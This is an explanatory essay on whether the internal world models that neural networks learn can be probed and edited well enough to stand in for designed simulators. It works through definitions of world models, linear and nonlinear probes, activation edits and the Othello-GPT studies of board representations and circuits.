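# Can the world models that networks learn be read and edited well enough to replace a designed simulator?

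## What is a world model, and what must one inside a network do to replace a separate one?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is anything in a computer system that represents the state of an environment. In a fuller sense, it also predicts how actions change that state. An ordinary chess program, for example, stores the position in 64 named variables, one per square, so a programmer can find out what stands on e4 by looking up the variable for e4. A neural network trained only on lists of moves, such as "e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6", to predict the next move is given no board and has no variable named e4. If its predictions are still mostly legal, it may have formed some representation of the board in its internal numbers, and people may be able to read and change that representation as they do the 64 variables.

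Conventional software is full of explicit representations like those variables. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Marcus gives the examples of physics engines and video games, which track the locations, properties and motions of a set of entities. He thinks large language models suffer for trying to do without such structures. An explicit world-model module is a separate component that holds the state and predicts the results of actions. It is a designed simulator if people wrote or checked its variables and rules, as with a chess rules engine. An internal world model forms inside a network while the network trains for some other task.

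People have designed simulators for chess and planetary orbits, but not for most of what people write about. When a network has an internal world model, it learned that model during training, so nobody had to design it. If these internal models could replace designed simulators, it would be far easier to carry out plans that base AI safety on an inspectable world model, such as the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal.

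### State and transition

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and adds that even a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, may implicitly contain a world model. Two senses account for much of this variety. In *Understanding World or Predicting Future?*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sort the literature into work on internal representations of the world and work on predicting its future states.

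The usual notation makes the difference exact. Write s_t for the state of the environment at time t, a_t for the action and o_t for what the agent observes. Leaving out Zhu's extra symbol for the particular environment, two probability distributions describe how things go:

s_{t+1} ~ p(· | s_t, a_t)

o_t ~ p(· | s_t)

The upper line is the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and an action. The lower line describes what the agent observes, which is often only part of the state. In chess, the state is the board plus a few details such as whose turn it is, and the transition rule allows only one next position for each move. The move-list network never observes the board, so it would have to work out s_t from the whole history of moves. A world model in the narrow sense is a usable stand-in for s_t, and one in the fuller sense also approximates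 the transition rule. Engineers can train a transition rule directly. In the simplest method that Ding and colleagues describe, the model predicts the next state, and training reduces the squared distance between that prediction and the actual next state.

Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a finer scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who grades models by the questions they can help to answer. Her example is the solar system. A look-up table returns memorised answers to a fixed set of queries. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. A gravitational simulator can answer that question because it includes the forces.

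A model can represent the world well but predict it poorly, or the reverse. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory observes in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that a model may infer a compact state good enough for decisions and still render poor images, while a video generator may produce striking footage without preserving hidden state or responding properly to interventions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that a plausible predicted future does not show that the model follows the chosen action faithfully or that the prediction is useful for a decision.

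Accurate prediction also does not guarantee a representation of the state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards from a look-up table of move sequences. The program never errs, but calling it a model of the game seems unhelpful. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a mathematical definition. It assumes that hidden variables generate the data, and it counts a network as having learned the world model if the network's representation recovers those variables up to a simple transformation. Many functions that do not recover the variables fit the data equally well, so training error cannot distinguish them from functions that do.

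A preference for simple functions might lead a network to form a world model. Zhang and colleagues measure simplicity by degree, roughly the largest number of binary inputs that a function multiplies together. Computing the hidden variables first never lowers the total degree for a single task, but it can for many tasks, because they share one representation. The theorem guarantees an advantage once the reductions in degree, summed over tasks, exceed d², where d is the number of hidden variables. It applies to idealised Boolean functions and a learner that minimises degree, so it gives a reason why internal world models could form but doesn't show that any given network has one.

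### Looking inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as words, parts of words or chess moves, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network processes the result. Both add their output to the token's running vector, which is called the residual stream. The network uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations.

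*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the residual stream as a shared channel that components read from and write to. Li and colleagues compare it to scratch paper, on which several layers may gradually build a world model while other layers are already using it.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a network may not have one neuron for "a white knight stands on e5". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) works from the hypothesis that networks represent features, meaning properties of the input such as this one, as directions in the space of activations. If feature i has direction W_i and strength x_i, the activation vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …. The features may be complicated functions of the input, but the activations are a linear function of the features. *Open Problems in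 Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts have such directions, from a strong version, in which all do. It reports evidence for the weak version and, in some models, counterexamples to the strong one.

The hypothesis can be applied with a probe, a small classifier that predicts what is on a square, such as e5, from the network's activations. The analyst runs the network on many games, saves the activations at some layer, labels each with the true content of e5, and trains the probe on them without changing the network. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer (thirteen for a chess square: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour) and picks the highest. Sixty-four such probes, one per square, give the whole board. A nonlinear probe has an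 extra layer or two and can find facts in a less direct form, but a strong enough one could compute the board itself rather than read it from the network.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews controls for interpreting probe accuracy. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels, which a probe can only memorise, and subtracted the accuracy on those from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones, so the high accuracy of nonlinear probes may owe more to memorisation than to the network. Another control replaces the trained network with a copy that still has its random starting weights. Probes do surprisingly well there too, because a random scramble of the input keeps much of its information. A probe accuracy of 87.8, to take Belinkov's example, therefore means little without the same probe's accuracy on the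 untrained copy.

### Present is not the same as used

Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that information is present, because the probe is trained after the network and its training does not involve the network's own predictions. A network could carry a perfect record of the board in one part of its activations and compute its moves from another. Belinkov cites two experiments on language that support this. In one, he and two co-authors trained networks on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to read the property. In the other, Elazar and colleagues erased properties from a language model's activations by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out the directions they found. Erasing a property that probes read well did not always hurt the model much. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that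 probes should be used only to generate hypotheses about which activations matter.

Testing such a hypothesis requires an edit, usually called an intervention in the literature. The analyst changes the activations while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as it would if the represented fact had changed. For a linear feature, the simplest edit is to add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations or subtract one from them.

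In 2017, Radford and co-authors found a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activation tracked whether a review was favourable. The network generated negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Transformers can need more than one such change, because later layers can still access unedited information from earlier tokens. In Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves, editing several layers worked better than editing one.

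Superposition, the storage of more features than a space has dimensions, also complicates edits. Elhage and colleagues demonstrate it with a small network that has to fit five features into two dimensions. If the features are usually active, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 90 percent of the time, it keeps all five and arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour. The network can tolerate this interference because the features seldom occur together.

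The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, so in larger spaces the overlap between any two can be slight. An analyst who pushes the activations along one direction may still slightly change many other features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks.

An input is out of distribution if it is unlike those in the training data. For a network trained on expert games, a position reached through random legal moves would be an example. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Gary Marcus used only even numbers to train a network to return its input unchanged. The network worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones.

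Researchers disagree about what makes an input "unlike" the training data. Balestriero and colleagues ask whether it falls outside the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, and in a hundred or more dimensions nearly every new input does. François Chollet asks instead whether it lies off the lower-dimensional surface that natural data occupy. Under either definition, a probe or an edit can be trusted only on the kinds of input it has been tested on. Sharkey and colleagues want analysts to test probes out of distribution as well, because such high-dimensional activations contain many accidental correlations. An edit can also leave the distribution by itself, by creating activations that no real game would produce.

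### When a representation counts as a world model

Li and colleagues turn these tools into a definition. They treat the network as a function f from inputs X to outputs Y and cut it at an intermediate point, where the activations form a space Z. The function then factors into two stages, f₁ from X to Z and f₂ from Z to Y. Behind the inputs stands the world W, which reaches the network only through an observation function α. A world model is a simpler space M with one map φ₁ from the world and another map g from the activations, such that

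φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. In words, a person who looks at the world and writes down a simplified description should get the same result as a person who reads the description off the activations. The map g is the probe, and it has to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear ones. The map φ₁ must be simple as well, or at least something a person can understand. Without these limits any function of the activations would count as a model of something.

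Their example is a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. W is a real living room. A camera (α) turns the room into images (X), and a network (f) turns the images into motor signals (Y). M is a floor plan marked with the robot's position. The network contains this model if a simple function of its activations gives the robot's position on the plan. It uses the model if the state of the plan is enough to determine how the robot moves. If A is the robot's motion and h maps motor signals to motion, this second requirement means that some function φ₂ from M to A satisfies h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g.

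Li and colleagues call a model that meets this requirement causal. A causally complete model would determine the entire output Y. They think such a model is possible for small synthetic tasks but unlikely ever to be found in ChatGPT.

Two more conditions exclude models that follow trivially from the data or from the task. A world model is "learned" only if no function as simple as g recovers M directly from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of relations such as country and capital, so finding those relations inside a language model does not by itself show that the network learned them. Similarly, Floris Takens proved that, for a system with n dimensions, windows of 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the whole system's dynamics. For the move-list network, the list determines the board completely,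 so an analyst has to check whether a weighted sum over the listed moves already yields the board. If input and activations differ too much in size for a fair comparison, Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and checking whether a probe does as well.

A world model is "emergent" only if no such simple function recovers M from the output. For example, a network trained to print the board has to represent the board, so that representation would not count as emergent.

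The definition is deliberately weak. It allows for approximate equality, where the world model explains only part of the behaviour and assorted heuristics may explain the rest. It also allows for "local" models that hold only for some states of the world, which Li and colleagues suspect is the best that general-purpose systems can achieve. They define a model of the state only and leave the effect of actions to future work, so a network could meet every condition without containing a transition rule.

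### Five jobs for a substitute

A designed simulator has to do more than that definition requires. The five jobs below are criteria chosen for this comparison, not a standard from the literature.

1. It reports the state. A rules engine gives a complete and exact answer about every square. A probe has to do the same for the board as a whole, which is harder than its accuracy on single squares suggests: if it is right 99 percent of the time on each square and its errors are independent, it returns a fully correct board only about 53 percent of the time.

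2. It predicts transitions. The engine computes the next position for any legal move, including moves that no sensible player would choose. With a move-list network, an analyst can append a move, run the network again and probe the new board. The answer has to agree with the rules for odd moves as well as for common ones.

3. Decisions depend on it. The search routine of a chess program works from the stored board, so an error there leads to errors in play. In a network, the board that a probe finds may sit beside other computations that settle the output, and only edits or removals can show which of them matter.

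4. It accepts a local change with only its proper consequences. Delete the knight on e5 from the stored position, and the engine drops that knight's moves, opens the lines it was blocking and leaves every unrelated fact alone. An edit to activations should achieve all of this and nothing else. A shift in the predicted move is weaker evidence, since interference could disturb other squares at the same time.

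5. It has a known range of validity. People can check the rules of chess in the engine's code and establish that they cover every legal position, and a gravitational simulator rests on assumptions that its builders can write down. For a network, someone has to establish on which inputs the probe's readings and the effects of edits hold, and to give a reason for expecting them to hold on inputs that nobody has tried.

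## What was found inside a network trained on Othello moves?

Much of the evidence on internal world models comes from Othello, a two-player game on an 8×8 board. Two black and two white discs start in the middle, each pair on a diagonal, and black moves first. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sets out the rules. A player puts a disc on an empty square so that it and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken line of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed discs then turn over to the player's colour. A player with no such move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. Whoever has more discs wins.

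The flips make the board hard to follow from a list of moves. Suppose a game starts with white on D5 and E4 and black on D4 and E5. Black opens with C5, which traps D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White replies with C6, which traps D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The move list is now "C5 C6". It doesn't include D5, which has changed colour twice, or show who made each move.

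### The network and its legal moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists. Its residual stream has 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill, since the four centre squares are occupied from the start. Each token began as a random vector, so nothing in the set-up indicated that C4 is next to B4. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. Random play has no strategy to learn, so the best possible predictor only needs to identify the legal moves.

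On games outside the training data, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. A second copy was trained on expert games from championships. Only about 140,000 of these games were available, and this copy's top prediction was illegal 5.17 percent of the time.

To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5. Black has four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was only 0.02 percent on sequences that had not occurred in training. Some test boards may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network receives only moves, so memorised sequences would not have helped.

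Scoring only the top prediction is lenient because it ignores the probability the network gives to other moves. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves, which is the chance that a move sampled from the network would be illegal. They found that this chance grows during the game, to 7.1 percent at move 58.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. A probe that labels every square empty is wrong 53 percent of the time. One that distinguished occupied squares from empty ones perfectly but assigned colours at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or about 26.5 percent of all squares. Linear probes did hardly better than that, with a lowest error in any layer of 20.4 percent, compared with 26.7 percent on a copy of the network with random weights.

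Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer did far better, with an error of 1.7 percent in the seventh layer. On the random copy the same kind of probe never got below 25.4 percent. The random copy's activations also contain information about the moves, so a probe able to work out the board for itself should have succeeded there too. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network does represent the board, but in a form that is nonlinear "in an essential way". (In the championship copy the lowest error was 9.4 percent, and Cao and colleagues cite evidence that this copy can treat a single board differently depending on the moves that led to it.)

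How well a linear probe could read the board depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced "black, white, empty" with "mine, yours, empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly at its best layer. With the colour labels, linear probes reached 75.0 percent and nonlinear probes 98.7 percent.

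The new labels suit the task because the network predicts alternating moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when it refers to a player's own discs and the opponent's.

### Why a linear probe cannot read the colour

A calculation shows how changing the labels can matter so much. For an occupied square, let m = +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t = +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then c = m × t, which is +1 for black and −1 for white.

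| Owner (m) | Turn (t) | Colour (c = m × t) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (mine) | +1 (black) | +1 (black) |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (white) | +1 (black) |
| +1 (mine) | −1 (white) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (yours) | +1 (black) | −1 (white) |

On a plot with m on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis, the four cases form the corners of a square. The two black cases are at the top right and bottom left, and the two white cases are at the other corners. The diagonals cross in the centre, so any straight line with both black corners on one side also has at least one white corner on that side.

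The algebra gives the same result. Suppose the network stores m and t as directions in its activations. A linear probe then computes a score am + bt + d and answers "black" if the score is positive. The scores of the two black cases are a + b + d and −a − b + d, and those of the two white cases are a − b + d and −a + b + d. Each pair adds up to 2d. The probe can therefore get both black cases right only if d is above zero, and both white cases right only if d is zero or below, so no choice of weights gets all four right.

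A nonlinear probe can compute the colour from m and t. Its hidden units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so two units are enough to compute |m + t|, the sum without its sign, which is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The probes of Li and colleagues could therefore have rebuilt the colour from these two values, which the network stores linearly. Their success showed that the network held the information, but not that it stored it nonlinearly.

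An earlier blog post by Nanda, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, gives direct evidence for this account. Nanda trained one linear colour probe only on positions with black to move and another only on positions with white to move. Each worked well on its own half of the data, and the two were nearly each other's negatives. The formula c = m × t predicts this, because the colour is m when one player is to move and −m when the other is.

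Under this description, a disc that isn't flipped changes its label every turn. In the opening above, the disc on E4 stays white, so it is "yours" at the start, "mine" after C5 and "yours" again after C6. The disc on D5 flips both times, so it stays "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (parts of an attention step that each gather information from chosen earlier tokens) that attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's.

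### How much the probe adds to the list of moves

Part of a probe's accuracy may come from facts that are easy to get from the moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how much by giving a classifier facts about each square, such as whether anyone had played there, which player had done so and how long ago, without simulating any disc flips. The classifier was right on 80 percent of squares for the colour labels and 81 percent for "mine, yours, empty".

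Garg's linear probe for colour, at 74 percent, did worse than this classifier, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine, yours, empty" reached 98.6 percent, which closes more than 92 percent of the gap between the classifier's 81 percent and a perfect score. A linear probe can therefore read the results of the flips from the network's activations, which it cannot do from simple facts about the moves. This largely meets the condition in the 2025 definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg that a "learned" model must not be recoverable from the input by an equally simple function.

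If errors on different squares are independent, an accuracy of 99.6 percent per square gives a fully correct board only about 77 percent of the time. Nanda and colleagues also found that accuracy falls towards the end of the game.

Some of the probe's directions have a clear origin. A square is empty only until its token appears in the list of moves. In the first layer, attention copies the earlier moves into the last token's residual stream. Nanda and colleagues compared the vector that attention writes for each move with the probe's "empty" direction for that square, and the two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine of −0.86. After this attention step, a probe could already tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy. Ownership takes longer to compute because it depends on flips. Another linear probe could identify the discs that the latest move had flipped.

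The directions for different squares are also related. Linear probes for the whole board have 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced them with a probe that has one vector for each square, one vector for each state and a rule for combining the two. It reached 99 percent accuracy with little more than half the parameters. The state vectors need only two dimensions. One separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". The representation is therefore something like a table with a row for each square and the same possible entries in every row.

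### Two ways to change a disc

To test whether the network uses the board to choose its moves, Li and colleagues changed one disc at a time in the activations. Their method uses gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights:

1. Run the network on a partial game up to a chosen layer and take the last token's activations, x.
2. Write down a target board B′, which is the board that the probe reads from x with one disc changed.
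3. Measure the loss L, the gap between the probe's answer and B′. Work out how L would change with each of the 512 numbers in x, and shift them all slightly in the direction that lowers it: x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of the step. Repeat for a number of steps. The probe and the network's weights stay fixed.
4. Put x′ in place of x, run the next layer and edit its output in the same way. Continue to the last layer.
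5. Read off the predicted moves.

Because their probe is linear, Nanda and colleagues could simply add a direction. To make D5 "mine", they took the probe's weights for that answer as a vector p and added a multiple of it at every layer:

x′ = x + αp

Suppose p has length 1 and points from "yours" towards "mine", and the activations have a coordinate of −3 along it. Adding 6p changes the coordinate to +3, so the probe now classifies the disc as "mine". To erase a disc, the researchers added the "empty" direction for its square.

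Both groups scored an edit by comparing the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight. Each illegal move among those eight counted as one error, as did each legal move missing from them. For comparison, they also scored the unedited network against the edited board. Li and colleagues tested edits made by gradient descent, and Nanda and colleagues tested edits made by vector addition, on sets of 1,000 cases.

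| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, flipping a disc, board reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, flipping a disc, board not reachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The numbers without an edit are small because one disc affects only a few legal moves. The two lists are equally long, so each illegal move in the network's list takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6 percent of cases contained any error, and an average of 0.02 means at most 1 percent.

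Boards that no legal game can reach are the harder test, because they cannot have appeared in training and the network cannot have memorised their legal moves. Edits work on these boards too, which suggests that the network computes legal moves from the contents of individual squares rather than looking up familiar positions. But each of these boards differs by only one disc from the board that the probe read before the edit, so the test covers only positions close to those in ordinary play.

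Nanda and colleagues also edited positions from the second half of the game. Errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11, although at that stage the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. In another test, they picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so this direction affects the output too, but the edit is much less exact.

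The score depends only on the ranking of the moves, so it can count an edit as a complete success even when a newly legal move is still much less likely than the other legal moves. In the case studies in Nanda's blog post, which used a cruder edit at a single layer, newly legal moves tended to get less probability than moves that had been legal all along. A legal move there typically has a log probability of about −2, or 14 percent, and an illegal one about −11, or 0.002 percent. An edit that raises a move from −11 to −4 makes it about a thousand times more likely, but still only about one-seventh as likely as the other legal moves.

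### Using edits to explain a move

Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time to find out which discs a prediction depends on, recording how far the probability of the network's preferred move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

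When a move would flip several discs in a row, only the disc next to the new one had a large effect. This agrees with the rules. Suppose black plays at the end of a row that continues white, white, black. If the nearer white disc becomes black, the new disc no longer encloses anything and the move is illegal. If the farther one becomes black, the move still encloses the nearer disc and stays legal. However, when a move flips discs along two lines at once, no single edit makes it illegal, so the map can show little effect for discs that the network uses.

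### Why one edit is not enough

A single edit at a single layer often fails, because later layers partly restore the original board. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer. When they probed the next layer, the disc had its old colour again. They repeated the edit at each later layer, and eventually the old colour stopped coming back.

One cause is the unedited information in earlier tokens, which attention copies to the last token. Nanda and colleagues suggest two others. Later layers may use pre-edit information that remains in the residual stream. The network may also compensate for the edit, as some language models do when an analyst disables one of their components. Nanda notes that Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so encourages redundant copies of important information.

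The choice of layers to edit also matters. Li and colleagues got their best results when they started editing at the fourth layer. If they started earlier, they disturbed layers that did not yet represent the board reliably. If they edited only the last layers, they could change the board that the probe read, but too little computation remained for the edit to change the predicted moves accordingly.

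Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, studied this by editing one layer at a time. They took two possible continuations of a game and changed the activations after the second so that the probe read the board of the first. They then checked whether the predictions also came to resemble those for the first. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect, even though the linear probe read the board there with 99.5 percent accuracy, so the network seems to no longer use the board by that stage.

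### Can the board be set like a variable?

In an Othello program, a programmer sets D5 to white once, and every later step uses the new value. Othello-GPT has a separate version of D5's colour in each layer, which it keeps recomputing from the list of moves. An edit overrides these versions one by one but leaves the moves that produced them unchanged.

The reported scores also cover only the next move. To continue a game from an edited board, an analyst would add that move to the list and run the network again, but the edit would not have changed the new last token. The analyst would probably have to edit that token too, after working out what the altered disc should have become after the move. The experiments show that the network can compute legal moves from an altered board, but they do not test whether it can compute the next board from an altered board and a move, as a transition rule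 does.

Unlike an assignment in a program, an edit also needs a strength. Nanda reported in a post that the strength mattered a fair bit and that changing two discs at once worked less well than changing one. Lee and colleagues later did better, with almost no errors when they changed several squares at once, at every layer. But in each test case they tried every combination of ten strengths for the edited squares. This shows that suitable strengths exist, but not that an analyst could find them without already knowing the right answer.

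Side effects on other squares are harder to assess. Li and colleagues tried to limit them by adding a penalty for changes to the other 63 squares. The average error in this test was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, depending on its weight, so the penalty gave no clear benefit. The scoring also misses some side effects, since an accidental change to a disc counts as an error only if it alters which moves are legal.

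For a single prediction, the board in Othello-GPT behaves much like a variable that people can set, and the moves the network predicts closely match the rules. This is good evidence that the network's decisions depend on the board, which is the third of the five jobs for a substitute. The evidence on the fourth job, making a local change with only its proper consequences, covers legal moves one step ahead.

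### Other networks

The finding also holds for some smaller networks. Hazineh and colleagues trained versions with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from one-layer networks. But editing this internal board did not change the predicted moves as expected, so the one-layer networks apparently did not use it. A network with four layers and one head did use its internal board, and its results were similar to those of the full-sized network.

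The finding also holds when the rules change. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on variants of Othello, including one in which enclosed discs disappear instead of changing colour. Linear probes for "mine, yours, empty" worked in every variant, and vector addition changed the predicted moves as it had in the original game. In networks trained on two variants together, probe directions from one game could edit the other game's board almost as well as that game's own directions could. Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once and caution that editing fewer may be enough.

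The evidence from other architectures is less direct. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello games. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent.

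Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and the mapped activations had average cosine similarities of 69 to 97 percent. They take this as strong evidence that such models learn the board, though they did not probe for the contents of individual squares or edit them. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games they still chose illegal moves 27 to 38 percent of the time. Their activations could be similar because the models all track which squares have been used, even if they don't correctly track who owns each disc.

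## Does the Othello network follow one procedure or many local rules?

A designed simulator exposes its update rule as well as its state. Chawla and colleagues define an Othello-like game by its starting board, a rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that gives the next board after a move. In an ordinary program, the update rule is a few lines of code that check for enclosed discs the same way in all eight directions, wherever the new disc is. The edits showed that Othello-GPT's predictions depend on its internal board, but they didn't show how the network computes that board from a list of moves.

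Othello-GPT must process many moves at once, because it has too few layers to update the board one move at a time, as the program does. A transformer processes all the tokens in parallel, and in each layer a token can use only what earlier tokens computed in previous layers. Suppose the board after move 20 is complete in the sixth layer. The token for move 21 can use that board only in the seventh layer, and the token for move 22 can use its result only in the eighth. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board this way would take as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60. Othello-GPT has eight. For a network trained on a 6×6 board, the blog post *othello gpt 1* (2025) says a step-by-step update would take 31 layers, while about five seem to be enough.

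### Empty squares

The network can easily compute which squares are empty by processing the moves in parallel, because the order of the moves doesn't matter. First-layer attention only has to pass the earlier moves to each later token.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note from a reverse-engineering project that Jennifer Lin and co-authors published in 2024, traces this circuit. One attention head in the first layer passes on the square played one turn earlier, and another does the same for two turns earlier. Other heads attend to every second move further back, so the two players' moves arrive through different heads. The first feed-forward network handles the latest move. It has one neuron for each of the 60 playable squares, which fires when that square is the latest move and marks it as "not empty". The note confirms the attention-head route for moves one and two turns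 back, but its account of older moves is a conjecture.

Nanda and colleagues tested the broadcast by replacing the move A4 in 4,569 partial games with another move that kept the game legal. They then measured how each attention head's output changed the probe's estimate that A4 was empty. Different heads responded depending on which player had played A4.

People can read this part of the update almost like code, though the network also does some work that seems redundant. In the 6×6 network, *othello gpt 1* found a head in the third layer that seems to recompute whether square D5 is empty. The first layer has already determined this, and the post doesn't explain why the network would do it again.

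### Who owns a disc

Ownership is harder because it depends on the order of moves. A disc's owner depends on who placed it and how often it has flipped since. Each flip depended on who owned the other discs in the line at that moment, and therefore on earlier flips. A program can compute each board from the previous one, but the network has to work out all the boards at the same time.

*othello gpt 1* proposes that its network might first mark every disc that a move could have captured, then correct the marks in later layers as more information becomes available. Readings from the full-sized network fit this proposal. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues were right on 90.9 percent of squares in the first layer and 97.2 percent in the third, and their accuracy peaked in the seventh.

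Lin and co-authors found that the network's representation of a square often changes back and forth in the early layers. They concluded that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. Their best guess was that it uses only these rules, a "bag of heuristics", but they could not rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm.

### One rule in full

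A second note from the project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes one of these rules, which shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

The rule is a reasonable guess. A4 is on the edge and D4 is one of the four centre squares, which are never empty, so when B4 and C4 are occupied, an unbroken line of discs runs from the edge to the centre. A player who has just taken A4 has often captured discs along that line. Those discs now belong to the player who has just moved, so they are "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

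The network carries out the rule in its first two layers:

1. When A4 is the latest move, its detector neuron in the first layer fires. This pushes neuron 421 in the second layer to fire as well.
2. If B4 is empty, neuron 377 in the first layer blocks neuron 421. Three attention heads keep neuron 377 silent when B4 occurs earlier in the list.
3. If neuron 421 fires, it adds a vector to the residual stream that moves B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine".

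The neuron behaves as if the network checks C4, though the note does not trace how. In 13 of 50 test games, the move A4 left at least one of B4 and C4 empty or "mine". The neuron did not fire in the six games where one of these squares was empty. It fired in the other seven, where both squares were occupied but at least one was still "mine" because A4 had captured discs in some other direction. This pushed the network's representation of the board towards a wrong answer, which later layers corrected in all seven games, by the fifth layer at the latest.

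The official rule depends on who owns the discs between A4 and the far end of the line. The network's rule only requires those squares to be occupied. A likely reason is that the second layer already has reliable information about which squares are occupied, while the network is still computing who owns the discs.

This rule alone accounts for only 20 to 25 percent of a single shift, in which the network's reading of C4 in one game moved from undecided to "yours". Two other neurons that also respond to few positions and push several squares in the same line account for more of it. Lin and co-authors also report that the rule doesn't hold when shifted to other parts of the board. The note does not establish whether the network builds the whole board from such rules.

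### Finding rules automatically

Tracing rules by hand is slow, so Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search with decision trees in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained one tree per neuron on 6,000 games. Each tree predicts how strongly its neuron fires by checking up to four yes-or-no facts in turn. These facts can concern the state of a square ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), the latest move, or which discs that move flipped. The researchers then turned the branches with high activation into readable conditions, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is yours, and the one after that is mine".

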